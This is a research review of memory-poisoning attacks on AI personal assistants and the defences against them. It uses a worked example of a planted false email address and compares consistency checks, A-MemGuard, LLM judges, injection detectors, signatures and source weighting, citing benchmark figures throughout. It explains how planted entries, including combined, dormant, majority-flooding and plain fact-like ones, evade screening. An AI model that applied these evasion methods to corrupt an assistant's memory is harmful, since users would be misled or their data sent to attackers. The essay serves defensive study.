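A write-time check has to accept or reject a new entry without information about which entries the assistant will later retrieve together. In a combined-record attack, one planted entry might mention that Maya has a separate account for family photographs, and a later one might give an address for that account. Neither entry replaces her usual address or tells the assistant to do anything unusual, and the assistant can reach the harmful conclusion only by combining them.

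Gao and colleagues process such entries in the order they arrive. The check can compare the second entry with the first, but not with later entries or with the request that will lead the assistant to combine them. It also can't treat entries as suspicious just because they could be combined, since true memories combine in the same way. For example, if the memory contains one entry that Maya lives in Leeds and another that Dana will visit her in August, the assistant should be able to work out where Dana is going.

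Even so, the consistency check reduced combined-record corruption from 51.73% to 22.54%. This may be partly because an attack fails if any entry it needs is rejected. If each attack needed two entries and the check judged them independently, rejecting about a third of the entries would produce this reduction. The same effect could explain why the novelty filter did better against combined records than against single ones.

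The attack also fails if the search doesn't return every part. Averaged over the write-time defences, in 39% of combined-record cases the records got into memory but didn't all reach the model together. The retrieval method strongly affects this. With 500 background records in Mem0 and no defence, the corruption rate for combined-record attacks was 38–41% when the search used keywords and embeddings, and 8–12% when it used embeddings alone.

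A dormant entry can look harmless because it doesn't contradict anything at the time it is stored. Dana's address while abroad can coexist with her home address. Real preferences often have such conditions, so a rule against conditional entries would remove useful memories. The check reduced dormant corruption from 76.72% to 27.80%, a larger relative reduction than for combined records. Gao and colleagues don't break this down by signal, but some dormant entries presumably still contained a conflicting address or update wording. The dormant entries that got through retained much of their effect. Across the write-time defences, a planted entry still influenced the answer in 47% of dormant cases, compared with 26% of single-record cases.

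In a further experiment, the researchers deleted the planted entries from the store and repeated the retrieval, which corrected 90% to 96% of the corrupted answers, depending on the level of attack. They identified the planted entries from the benchmark's own list, which Dana's assistant wouldn't have. An assistant could instead examine entries when it retrieves them, since the request and the memories it is about to combine are both available by then.

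## Comparing the reasoning that related memories lead to

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a consensus check for agent memory that runs when an assistant retrieves its memories. It addresses the problem that a memory can look harmless until a particular request comes along. For example, a note to prioritize emails that look urgent seems reasonable, but it helps a scammer who fakes urgency. The system therefore compares what each memory would lead the assistant to do, whereas Sharma's simpler baseline compared one answer from memory with one from training. A-MemGuard works well when several memories bear on the same request, but many facts about a user appear in only one memory.

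### How the check works

A-MemGuard handles each request in five steps:

1. It retrieves the $K$ memories most similar to the request. The default is four.
2. For each memory separately, the model explains how that memory would lead to a response. It then reduces the explanation to a reasoning path, which is a chain of people, things and the relations between them.
3. It scores how far each path departs from the whole set of paths.
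4. It drops the memories whose paths depart too far and passes the rest to the assistant.
5. It stores each rejected path as a "lesson". Before acting, the assistant compares its plan with these lessons and reconsiders if the plan resembles one.

If $\hat\rho_i$ is the path from memory $m_i$, $\hat P$ is the set of all $K$ paths and $\tau$ is a threshold, the memories that remain are

$$M_{\text{kept}}=\{m_i : S(\hat\rho_i,\hat P)\le\tau\}$$

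Wei and colleagues tried three versions of the score $S$. One converts each path into an embedding $e_i$ and measures its distance from the average of them all:

$$s_i=1-\cos(e_i,\bar e),\qquad \bar e=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e_j$$

Another version uses DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that labels a point as noise when too few others lie near it. In the version used for the main results, a language model reads all the paths, writes a "consensus plan" and labels each path as consistent or inconsistent with it, without using a numerical threshold.

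When there is only one path ($K=1$), the three versions treat it differently, but none of their results depends on whether the memory is true. The embedding version always keeps the path, because the average is the path itself and the distance is 0. DBSCAN would label the path as noise and drop it if a cluster needs at least two members. The language model would derive the consensus plan from the path and then compare the path with that plan, so it would presumably find them consistent.

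The judge's prompt also asks whether each path is safe, so the judge could catch a dangerous memory without any comparison. But in one setting, removing that question raised attack success only from 36% to 38%, while removing the comparison and the lessons together raised it to 71%.

### Results on memories of past tasks

The main tests attacked two agents by planting records in their memory and activating them with a trigger phrase. One agent, EHRAgent, writes code to answer questions about patients' health records. The other answers yes/no questions from StrategyQA that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether a Pict would be confused by Old English. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) later ran A-MemGuard on newer models as a baseline for their own defence. The table shows how often the attack succeeded from start to finish, without a defence and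 with A-MemGuard, when the agents used the same type of retrieval.

| Study | Model | Health records | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 100% → 36% | 36% → 23% |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% → 36% | 48% → 43% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | 100% → 65% | 60% → 7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% → 12% | 80% → 62% |

A-MemGuard helped in every row, but by very different amounts. On a second set of health records, Liu and colleagues measured drops from 100% to 12% and from 38% to 4%.

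The abstract of *A-MemGuard* (ICML 2026) reports that attack success fell by over 95%. That figure fits the retrieval stage on health records, where the planted memory's success fell from 100% to about 2%. Across all the combinations of model and retrieval method that Wei and colleagues tested, start-to-finish attack success fell by 64–94% on health records and 11–36% on StrategyQA.

A-MemGuard also cut the average success rate of an attack that enters memory through ordinary-looking questions, from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 63% to 23% with Llama. On tasks without an attack, accuracy sometimes rose, but on health records it fell from 83% to 71% with GPT-4o-mini.

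On health records, attack success fell from 42% to 4% when the agent retrieved eight memories instead of two, and accuracy without an attack rose from 47% to 66%. Wei and colleagues explain that more memories produce a stronger consensus. This works if the additional memories concern the same kind of task, but Dana's whole store contains only one address for Maya, so retrieving more memories would not provide another to compare it with.

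### Why personal facts are different

EHRAgent and the StrategyQA agent store earlier questions and how they answered them. Researchers often call this experiential memory, which can include past attempts, successes, failures and general strategies. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) contrasts it with factual memory, which, in an assistant, holds detailed information about one user. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) defines factual memory more broadly, to include past events and the state of the outside world. None of the experiments in Wei and colleagues' paper used a store of facts about a user.

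Past tasks are easier to compare because similar tasks need similar steps. An agent that has looked up prescriptions for a hundred patients has a hundred records of much the same procedure, although the patients and drugs differ. A planted record that adds a step stands out. In one of the paper's case studies, a planted memory contained an instruction to disguise the agent's answer with a code, and none of the other memories led to such a step.

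A false personal fact usually changes only the last item in a path. Maya's false email address gives the path "Maya → has email address → maya@post.example", and her real address would give the same path with a different last item. If no other memory gives her address, neither the order of the steps nor the relations between them can show which address is right.

Wei and colleagues report that harmless and malicious interactions shared fewer than 1% of their relations on average, which they take as evidence that harmful reasoning has a recognisable structure. But two groups of harmless interactions might also share very few relations, especially if they concern different subjects, and they don't report that comparison. Even if harmful procedures are usually distinctive, Maya's false address involves no unusual procedure.

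Torres and colleagues say A-MemGuard can't be applied to fact-based memory, which has no reasoning paths to compare. They say this in their review of earlier defences and didn't test it. The claim is slightly too strong, because a memory store can hold several facts about one subject, as Dana's does about choir practice.

For Maya's address, however, the objection holds. When Dana asks the assistant to send Maya some photographs, it might retrieve these four entries:

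| Entry | What its path contributes |
|---|---|
| 7. Maya's email address is maya@post.example. | an address |
| 2. Dana's sister Maya lives in Leeds. | no address |
| 6. Dana's dentist has moved to 14 Mill Lane. | nothing relevant |
| 8. Dana takes no calls after six on Tuesdays because of choir. | nothing relevant |

The outcome depends on whether the judge counts the entries that give no address. If it ignores them, entry 7 alone forms the consensus. If it counts them, it may drop entry 7 as the exception, but it would also drop Maya's real address if only one entry gave it.

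The paper's case study suggests that the judge sometimes drops harmless memories for this reason. Besides the planted memory, it excluded a harmless one that was related to the question but didn't directly answer it. Such a mistake can last, because A-MemGuard saves the rejected path as a lesson. If it rejected the dentist's new address once, a later plan to send Dana to 14 Mill Lane would resemble a stored mistake.

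Personal assistants also need experiential memory, as Torres and colleagues point out, and the check could protect it. If Dana's assistant has booked twenty train journeys, a planted record in which it forwards the ticket to a stranger would differ from the records of those bookings.

### Tests with five kinds of manipulation

*MemForm*, a benchmark by Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), provides direct evidence of what happens when there is only one record. It tests agents that turn past experiences into a reusable policy of at most 120 words. In one scenario, a customer support agent must decide when to merge duplicate tickets. Merging is right if the account and order numbers match, but the attacker wants the agent to merge tickets in other cases too.

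The benchmark has 1,016 cases, each with a clean and a poisoned version, and covers five kinds of manipulation:

- **Content** manipulation writes the bad policy directly into memory.
- **Evidence** manipulation replaces some genuine experiences with invented ones.
- **Scope** manipulation uses only genuine experiences, but arranges them so that an action suited to one situation seems right everywhere.
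- **Selection** manipulation changes which genuine experiences the agent keeps from a fixed pool.
- **Path** manipulation keeps the same experiences and changes the order in which the agent processes them.

Pan and colleagues adapted A-MemGuard because their agents lack the retrieval and planning stages that the original requires. Their version derives a reasoning path from each experience and sets aside experiences whose paths depart from the consensus. The table gives attack success on multiple-choice questions without a defence and with this version. The last column shows how many records the check set aside in the clean and poisoned cases with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

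| Manipulation | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Set aside (clean / poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 31.7% → 31.7% | 20.4% → 20.4% | 0% / 0% |
| Evidence | 66.2% → 63.9% | 19.1% → 30.7% | 27% / 16% |
| Scope | 70.4% → 66.1% | 46.9% → 46.3% | 46% / 18% |
| Selection | 68.9% → 69.9% | 52.4% → 55.4% | 27% / 16% |
| Path | 56.8% → 21.4% | 37.1% → 14.2% | 34% / 29% |

The Content row matters most for unique facts. The agent has only one memory of such a fact, so no consensus exists and the adapted check skips validation. Pan and colleagues stress that skipping validation does not mean judging the record safe, but the memory still reaches the agent and attack success doesn't change.

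In the other four rows, the check set aside more records from clean histories than from poisoned ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that genuine experiences can vary enough to look inconsistent, while poisoned histories can be consistent with one another. Dana's real life varies in the same way, so consistency alone would be a poor sign that an entry is true, even where several entries exist.

Only Path manipulation became much less effective. Its histories contain equal numbers of experiences favouring the right action and the attacker's action, and their order determines which action the agent prefers. Setting some experiences aside may reduce the effect of that order. This is useful protection for an agent that learns from experience, but a single statement of Maya's address has no order to manipulate.

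The check's false alarms seem to have done little damage in these tests. Of the questions that the undefended agents answered correctly, the check caused errors on 2.4% with DeepSeek and 5.2% with Claude. But the agents could also answer those questions correctly with no memory, so losing a genuine record often made no difference. By contrast, if Dana's assistant loses the record of where the dentist is, it has no other way to know.

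These results don't measure how well the original A-MemGuard would perform on the same cases. The adapted version used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to judge the paths, and a stronger judge might set aside fewer genuine records. A stronger judge would still have nothing to compare in the Content cases.

### When planted entries form the majority

A-MemGuard assumes that most of the memory is genuine. If planted entries outnumber genuine ones among the retrieved memories, the false version becomes the consensus and the true one looks anomalous. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, found that A-MemGuard did not reduce attack success at all on a health-records task once planted entries were the majority.

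The Evidence cases in MemForm have a similar imbalance. On average, three of the four experiences in a poisoned history are invented. A-MemGuard was not designed for these conditions, which may explain why it helped so little with DeepSeek. With Claude, attack success rose from 19% to 31%, perhaps because the check sometimes removed the remaining genuine experience.

Planted memories can outnumber genuine ones among those an agent retrieves, even if the store holds hundreds of genuine records. If the agent retrieves four memories, for example, three could be planted ones that closely match the request, and a consistency check could then favor them over the fourth. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of planted memories in steps from 4 to 64, A-MemGuard gave only partial protection and let many attacks through at the higher levels.

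An attacker needs far fewer entries to outvote a personal fact. Even if Dana later adds Maya's real address, the store has only one entry for each address. As with SeCon-RAG's centre test, the distance score gives no basis for choosing between the two.

Two planted copies of the false address would outnumber Dana's correction. A-MemGuard might then drop the real address and save the reasoning based on it as a lesson, which would make the assistant reconsider any later plan to use that address. Merging the two false copies would restore the tie, but it wouldn't show which address is right.

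### Whether different facts can check one another

Entries don't have to repeat a fact to provide evidence about it, which is the best reply to these objections. A person's home, job, health and habits limit one another, so a false entry might conflict with several true ones on other subjects. A check that searches only for a second copy of the fact would miss this evidence.

Comparing the reasoning that related memories lead to can expose a planted one. For example, Dana's store might also record that Dana lives in York and cycles to work in about twenty minutes. An attacker who wants Dana's parcels plants an office address in Edinburgh. No other entry gives the office's address, but nobody could cycle from York to Edinburgh in twenty minutes. A model that reads the three entries together could detect the conflict.

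A-MemGuard might still miss it, because it derives each path from one memory at a time. The entry about York doesn't rule out an office in Edinburgh, and neither does a twenty-minute cycle ride. The conflict appears only when the model combines all three memories. The judge reads all the paths together and might notice the conflict, but its task is to find the path that differs from the others, and the three paths answer different questions.

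The same approach fails for Maya's email address. Bayes' rule shows what the other entries would have to contribute. If $v$ means that an entry is true and $C$ stands for the other entries, then

$$\frac{P(v\mid C)}{P(\neg v\mid C)}=\frac{P(v)}{P(\neg v)}\times\frac{P(C\mid v)}{P(C\mid\neg v)}$$

For the Edinburgh office, the last ratio is close to zero, because Dana's home and commute would be very unlikely if the office were there. For Maya's address, it is about 1, because Maya's home in Leeds, Dana's diet and the dentist's move are equally likely whether the address is real or false. A better model wouldn't help, since these entries contain no evidence about the address.

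Many facts fall between these examples. A false office address in York would fit Dana's commute. The other entries limit the attacker to one area, but that area contains thousands of addresses.

Models also have trouble detecting indirect conflicts that do exist. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory out of date without mentioning it. In one, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. In another, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion indoors during relentless dry heat, which suggests that they have moved away. The questions tested whether the model detected the change, rejected a request based on the old fact and adjusted its advice.

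The best model answered 55.2% of questions correctly overall. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer ones may do better. Chao and colleagues found that models had particular difficulty when a change in one part of the user's life should have affected memories about another.

The scenarios in *STALE* contain honest changes and no attacks, so the later remark is right and the older memory is out of date. If Dana's assistant always trusted the later remark, it would accept the Edinburgh office and conclude that Dana had moved or stopped cycling. Always trusting the older memory would block genuine changes, as MemPoison's consistency check can. The conflict is a good reason to ask Dana, but it doesn't show which entry is false.

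## What the text of a single entry can reveal

If no other entry bears on a fact, a check can still examine the text of the entry that states it. Some planted entries are easy to recognise this way, such as an order to copy all future mail to an outside address. A plain false statement is much harder to recognise, because an honest user could have said the same thing.

### One sentence from two sources

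Suppose the sentence in entry 7, "Maya's email address is maya@post.example," could have entered Dana's store in either of two ways:

- Dana gave Maya's real address in a chat, and the assistant saved it.
- An attacker who owns the address put it in an email to Dana, and the assistant saved the same sentence.

Dana's other seven entries are the same in both cases. A check that receives only the new sentence and the rest of the store gets identical input each time, so it must give the same verdict. If its verdicts vary from run to run, as a language model's can, it is equally likely to accept the sentence in both cases.

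The original messages did differ. The email had a sender, a subject line and perhaps an odd reason for mentioning Maya. A check run on the email could use those details, but the saved sentence doesn't contain them.

A check can use text to identify suspicious kinds of entry, because users and attackers write some sentences at very different rates. For example, an instruction to copy all mail to a stranger is probably planted, and a check that rejects it will seldom be wrong. But a check can't tell from the text alone whether an entry that gives Maya's address is correct.

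### How much a warning changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the odds that an entry is planted once a detector has flagged it:

$$\frac{P(\text{planted}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{planted})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{honest})}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

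Suppose attackers planted 1 in every 200 saved entries. If a check flags planted and honest entries equally often, its likelihood ratio is 1, and a flagged entry still has a 0.5% chance of being planted. This is true of a consistency check that gives every lone entry the same result.

Suppose 100 of 20,000 entries are planted, and a detector catches 70% of planted entries and raises false alarms on 5% of honest ones. It would flag 70 planted entries and 995 honest ones. A planted entry is 14 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one, so a flag raises the probability that an entry is planted from 0.5% to about 6.6%. If the system deleted everything flagged, users would lose about 14 honest entries for each planted one removed, and 30 planted entries would remain.

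The detector would have to cut its false alarm rate to 0.35% for a flagged entry to be as likely planted as not. Two independent detectors, each with a ratio of 14, would together raise the probability to about 50%. In practice, a second detector would probably help less than that, because two programs that read the same sentence tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a legitimate entry about a bank transfer could easily trigger both.

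A 6.6% probability can still affect what the assistant should do. Under the rule given earlier, if a mistake does 20 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the assistant should use an entry only when the odds that it is true exceed 20 to 1. If every honest entry is true, those odds are 199 to 1 with no detector, about 14 to 1 if a detector flags the entry, and about 630 to 1 if it doesn't. The assistant should therefore use the entry unless the detector flags it.

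The figure of 1 in 200 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If attackers had planted 1 entry in 20, the same flagged entry would have a 42% chance of being planted.

### Sharma's impossibility theorem

Sharma presents a theorem about text-based filters that admit or reject each entry the assistant retrieves for a question. According to the theorem, if such a filter is deterministic and uses only the content, an attacker can always find a false entry that it admits.

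The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the embedding model and the retrieval method and can keep adapting with unlimited computation. It also assumes that fluent text exists arbitrarily close to any question in the embedding space. The proof adds a false claim to such a text. Sharma argues that if the text is long, the addition barely moves the embedding, so the entry still counts as relevant and the filter admits it.

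This proof is informal, and its last step fails for some filters. An entry close to the question will pass a filter that tests relevance, but a filter can test other things. For example, a filter that rejects every entry is deterministic, uses only content and never admits a false entry, so the theorem as worded is wrong. The claim about long texts also isn't proved in detail, and it doesn't obviously apply to a one-sentence entry like Maya's address.

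The two-case argument gives a simpler version that avoids these problems. If a useful filter has to admit "Maya's email address is maya@post.example" when the sentence is true, it must also admit the same sentence when an attacker has planted it. This version requires no assumption about embeddings, and the attacker needs only an ordinary sentence, not an unlimited search. It also covers filters that involve chance, which would admit the sentence equally often in both cases. A filter could still block the planted sentence by rejecting everything, but that makes the memory useless, as the reject-everything control in *MemPoison* showed.

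Both versions of the theorem show that no useful filter can be certified, because a certificate must hold against the attacker's best entry, and a single false entry that passes the filter would break it. Neither version limits how well a filter performs on average. Spam filters, for example, are worth running without a certificate. The theorem does not apply to Sharma's sampling scheme because the scheme ignores content and relies on a limit on the number of planted entries.

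Sharma concludes that a system must record where an entry came from when it saves it. The argument supports the slightly weaker claim that the check needs some information beyond the text.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, modelled an agent that stores, retrieves and acts on memories, then ran a model checker, software that explores every state a small system can reach. When the agent used a memory's content to decide whether it could act on that memory, the software found a sequence that broke the security rule, in which the agent stored untrusted text, rewrote it in its own words and later acted on the rewritten version. Relying instead on links between a memory and its sources also failed if rewriting could remove those links.

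One counterexample is enough to show that a gate is unsafe, so it matters little that the model has only three memory slots and at most two sessions. The choice of security rule matters more. The rule forbids important actions based on untrusted text that nobody has confirmed, even if the text is true. Sending Maya the photographs would also break the rule if her real address had arrived in an email. Louck's theorem is therefore about controlling what untrusted text can cause, not about how well a detector separates true entries from false ones.

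### Judges and injection detectors

The best evidence for reading single entries also comes from *MemPoison*. Without a defence, attacks that planted one entry succeeded in 45.37% of cases. A language-model judge reduced this to 12.11%, and PromptGuard, a small Meta classifier for detecting prompt attacks, reduced it to 12.57%. The consistency check reduced it further, to 4.77%. Across all types of attack, however, the success rate was lower with the judge (17.84%) than with the consistency check (20.09%). The judge's advantage came from entries that lie dormant until a later request, where the consistency check has fewer contradictions to find.

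Gao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, as the judge. They prompted it to assess whether a new memory is safe, appropriate and useful to store, and to check for suspicious instructions, unsafe changes to how the assistant operates, hidden changes to where data goes, and tampering with passwords or the addresses of online services. PromptGuard checks for similar features, including attempts to change the assistant's role and requests to send data out. These features concern what an entry would make the assistant do, and a detector can check for them even if no other entry mentions the subject.

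The benchmark suits this kind of detector. In its work-related cases, a harmful entry often names a new server or an outside recipient. The paper's illustrations use web addresses that contain the word "attacker". If the test cases do the same, a judge could reject some of them because of that word alone, although reviewers removed the most explicit cases.

Besides the entry's text, the judge's prompt includes a summary of existing memory and a label for the entry's source. Because of the summary, some of the judge's rejections may come from comparing entries. In the main tests, the harmless background notes appear to carry one label and the planted messages others, so the labels could have helped the judge tell them apart. Gao and colleagues don't report results without the label or the summary. PromptGuard apparently works from the text alone, and its similar result suggests that much of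 the judge's success on this benchmark came from the text.

We can only estimate how informative the judge's warnings were. Based on the corruption rates, we estimate that the judge stopped about 73% of the single-entry attacks that would otherwise have worked. If it also wrongly rejected 15% of harmless memories, the share that the benchmark's calibration target allowed, a warning's likelihood ratio would be about 5. A warning would then raise the probability that a memory is malicious from 0.5% to 2.4%.

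The judge probably raised fewer false alarms on the benchmark's own background notes. The models needed those notes to answer requests, and with no attack they answered 93.8% correctly with the judge and 94.4% without it. This is a strength, but the paper gives no results for the judge on genuine changes either, and these resemble the changes it looks for.

Dana's store shows how true entries can share the features that alarm a judge.

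| Feature | True entry that has it |
|---|---|
| A standing instruction | Dana takes no calls after six on Tuesdays because of choir. |
| A changed destination | Dana's dentist has moved to 14 Mill Lane. |
| A subject where mistakes are dangerous | Dana is allergic to penicillin. |

A sensible judge would accept all three, since none asks for anything suspicious. The entry with Maya's false address gives even less reason for suspicion, because it contains no instruction and announces no change. A very cautious judge might block it because private data could be sent to an email address, but it would then block Maya's real address too.

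An entry's subject can still help indicate whether it was planted. In an invented example, if 30% of planted entries and 3% of honest ones gave contact details, the subject alone would have a likelihood ratio of 10. An assistant could reasonably take more care with every stored address, but the extra suspicion would apply equally to true and false ones.

Looking for unusual wording works less well. *MemPoison* includes a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. Honest notes often have high perplexity because they contain codes, web addresses and configuration values, whereas planted entries are often ordinary prose. With this filter, accuracy without an attack fell from 94% to 61%, and the success rate of single planted entries rose from 45% to 50%. The filter may have removed honest notes that would otherwise have competed with the planted ones.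 A version that combined perplexity with other signals reduced the success rate to 21%, with accuracy of 93%.

### Fact-like entries that pass screening

Detectors perform worse when an attacker writes a plain statement. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested four prompt-injection defences on attacks that aim to enter an agent's memory. They divided the attacks into "strong-signal" attacks, which contain visible signs such as a command to remember something or heavy repetition, and "weak-signal" attacks, which look like ordinary facts, records of past tasks or procedures.

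The table shows their results, and its last column adds a calculation of the chance that a flagged text is an attack if 1 text in 200 is a weak-signal attack and the rest are harmless.

| Defence | Strong-signal attacks detected | Weak-signal attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that a flagged text is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% | 18% |
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% | 22% |
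| PIGuard, retrained | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% | 4% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% | 0.1% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model, gives the best balance. It detects fewer than half of the weak-signal attacks, but its warnings are useful. PIGuard's 22% is much less certain, because the published percentages fit a sample of about 300 harmless texts, in which 0.3% would be one false alarm. CommandSans and DataFilter flag harmless texts more often than weak-signal attacks, so a warning from either makes an attack of this kind less likely.

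Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks more than doubled its detection of weak-signal attacks, but its false alarms increased by an even larger factor, so a warning became weaker evidence of an attack. Dash and colleagues adapted PromptArmor to memory attacks, but the adapted version detected no more weak-signal attacks than the original and raised more false alarms.

Dash and colleagues describe weak-signal attacks as indistinguishable in meaning from legitimate content, which is too strong for some of their examples. One describes entering a password on an outside website as normal practice, which a careful reader would question whatever the wording. PromptArmor's 42.5% detection rate also shows that many of these texts contain some clue. Dash and colleagues ran the defences on incoming text, before the agent saved anything. A check on the saved entry might have fewer clues.

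Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested false statements with even fewer clues. The simulated users had long chat histories, and the planted text asserted wrong details in ordinary conversation. One user had 20 music playlists, but the planted text gave the number as 15. Karunanidhi's own memory system, Aegis, screened 360 such memories and rejected none. Accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%.

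The screening wasn't generally weak. With a language model as its final stage, it detected 74% of direct prompt injections and 83% of indirect ones, which arrive in material that an agent reads. It raised false alarms on 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained typical trigger words, and on at most 0.1% of two sets of ordinary text. (The abstract gives a false-alarm rate of 1.5% beside the 83%, but that rate belongs to the version without the language model.)

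While loading 124,462 genuine exchanges, this system refused 109 because they seemed to contain passwords or other credentials. All of its refusals in these tests were of honest text, so treating a refusal as a sign of a false fact would have been misleading.

Karunanidhi argues that a better content-only detector wouldn't help, because recognising a false statement generally requires knowledge from outside the text. The experiment covers only one system, whose rules and classifier look for injections and leaked secrets. A judge that looked for risky changes might have caught false statements on other subjects, such as payments, but a claim about 15 playlists would not have looked risky.

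The attacker in this study didn't adapt to the screening, and false statements still got through, which makes the result more worrying. But the store also contained the true number of playlists, so a check that compared entries could have found a conflict, which it couldn't for a unique fact like Maya's address.

Two other studies found that fluent planted text often gets past filters. Sharma tested a filter that combined banned keywords, a measure of randomness and a test for unusual meaning. With the filter, a single directly inserted entry succeeded in 13 of 15 scenarios, down from 14. When Sharma wrote policy text to avoid the filter, three planted entries succeeded in all 15. Sharma treats this as confirming the theorem, but testing one simple filter can only illustrate a claim about all filters. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MemMorph*, tested a perplexity filter, a trained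 classifier and a language-model auditor against planted records meant to change which tools an agent uses. More than half of the attacks still worked against each defence.

A detector's likelihood ratio depends on what attackers choose to write. PromptArmor's ratio is about 84 for strong-signal attacks and 43 for weak-signal ones. For a sentence that users and attackers write equally often, no detector can achieve a ratio above 1. Measurements on past attacks may overstate how well a detector will perform once attackers know about it.

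Screening can still reduce harm by forcing attackers to use less effective methods. In tests by Dash and colleagues, planted facts entered OpenClaw's memory in 8% of trials, compared with 68% for the most successful kind of command. An attacker who had to switch from commands to facts would therefore succeed much less often. Hermes saves information more freely, and its corresponding rates were 65% and 76%, so the same screening would help much less there.

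## Source records, outside evidence and user confirmation

The sentence in entry 7 would read the same whether Dana or an attacker had supplied Maya's address, so you can't tell who did by reading it more closely. A defence needs other information, such as a record of where the entry came from, evidence from outside the memory store, or an answer from Dana.

### What a signature proves

The SMSR system, whose voting stage limits how often one planted entry can win, also signs every entry. When the assistant saves something, a server uses a secret key $K$ to compute a short code, or tag, from the text, the session and the time:

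$$\text{tag}=\text{HMAC}_K(\text{text}\,\|\,\text{session}\,\|\,\text{time})$$

HMAC is a standard method for computing such codes, and the double bars mean that the server joins the three items. Before using an entry, the software recomputes the tag and ignores the entry if the result differs from the stored tag. An attacker without the key would have to guess a 256-bit number.

In Sharma's tests, signatures cut the success rate of text inserted directly into the database from 93–100% to 0%. The signatures didn't reduce accuracy on clean questions. But attacks that used the normal write path still succeeded 93–100% of the time, because the server signed those entries too.

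Entry 7 was saved through the normal write path, so a server would have signed it. The signature would prove that the assistant saved this sentence in a certain session and that nobody has changed it since. It would be no evidence of whether Maya uses the address.

Signatures can also protect a source label. SMSR's tag doesn't include one, but a server could sign "from an email" together with the sentence, so nobody could later relabel the entry as something Dana said.

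Such a label carries some information about risk. Suppose attackers planted 1 in 200 saved entries, always by email, and a quarter of all entries come from email. An entry from an email then has a 1 in 50 chance of being planted, four times the overall rate. But that chance is the same for the dentist's true address in entry 6 and Maya's false one in entry 7.

A more detailed record could tell them apart. The dental practice may have written to Dana from the same account for years, while the sender of the message about Maya had never written before. None of the earlier checks could use this difference. The difference isn't conclusive, because attackers sometimes take over real accounts, and a genuine friend of Maya's might be writing for the first time.

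### Ranking entries by source

A system can also use source labels to rank records, so that the model is less likely to receive those from weak sources. *MemPoison* tested a version that multiplies each record's relevance by a weight: 1.0 for trusted background notes, 0.7 for user input, 0.4 for results from tools and 0.3 for messages from other agents. The model then receives the three records with the highest weighted scores.

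| Attack | No defence | Reweighting by source |
|---|---|---|
| Single-record | 45.37% | 43.70% |
| Combined-record | 51.73% | 17.04% |
| Dormant | 76.72% | 71.79% |

Reweighting reorders the records, but a single planted record can move down a place or two and still be among the top three, which are the ones the model receives. A combined-record attack fails if any of its parts falls out of the top three, which probably explains the much larger reduction in that row.

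Ranking an entry lower has little effect when no other entry answers the question, as in Dana's store. Suppose Dana asks for Maya's address, and entry 7 has a relevance of 0.80, entry 2 (Maya lives in Leeds) has 0.45 and the others have 0.20. With a weight of 0.4 for email and 0.7 for chats, entry 7 scores 0.32, entry 2 scores 0.315 and the other chat entries score 0.14. Entry 7 stays in first place, and even in third place it would be the only entry with an address. The weight for email would have to fall below 0.175 to push entry 7 out of the top three. At that weight, Maya's real address would also drop out if it had arrived by email.

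Karunanidhi found the same problem in the Aegis memory system, which adds a bonus for trusted sources instead of multiplying. The system's score includes $w_s$ times the similarity to the question and $w_t$ times a trust value, which is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted entry ranks below a trusted one only when its lead in similarity is less than

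$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

With the default weights ($w_t=0.15$ and $w_s=0.60$), this margin is 0.175. The planted text led by about 0.32 because its author had worded it like the question. Accuracy under attack was 31.7% with the bonus and 30.0% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Larger weights for trust ($w_t=0.35$ and $w_s=0.45$) raised the margin to 0.54 and accuracy to 47.5%, compared with 85% on a clean store. But when Karunanidhi ran a test with no attack, in which the true answers had arrived through untrusted channels, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, because no memory containing the answer reached the model for any of the 120 questions. In a larger store, the same weights could hide the dentist's new address from Dana.

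Karunanidhi proposes limiting the share of the retrieved set that untrusted entries may fill, but has not built such a system. A limit of one place in three would prevent an attacker from flooding the set but still leave room for a single untrusted entry, whether true or false.

### A write policy that scores source and type

Torres and colleagues use source information earlier, when the assistant selects what to save. Their defence, AM-Sentry, has three levels of write policy and optional screening at retrieval. At the first level, a language model checks only whether an entry is likely to be useful.

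At the second level, the model scores an entry's origin $o$, type $t$, reliability $r$ and usefulness $u$ from 0 to 1. Ordinary code then computes two numbers:

$$U=0.6u+0.4r,\qquad V=t(1-o)$$

The policy saves the entry if $U$ is above 0.4 and the vulnerability score $V$ is below 0.6. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact.

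| Entry from an untrusted email | Vulnerability score | Result on this score |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to copy all mail to a stranger | 0.80 | rejected |
| An endorsement saved as a preference | 0.40 | passes |
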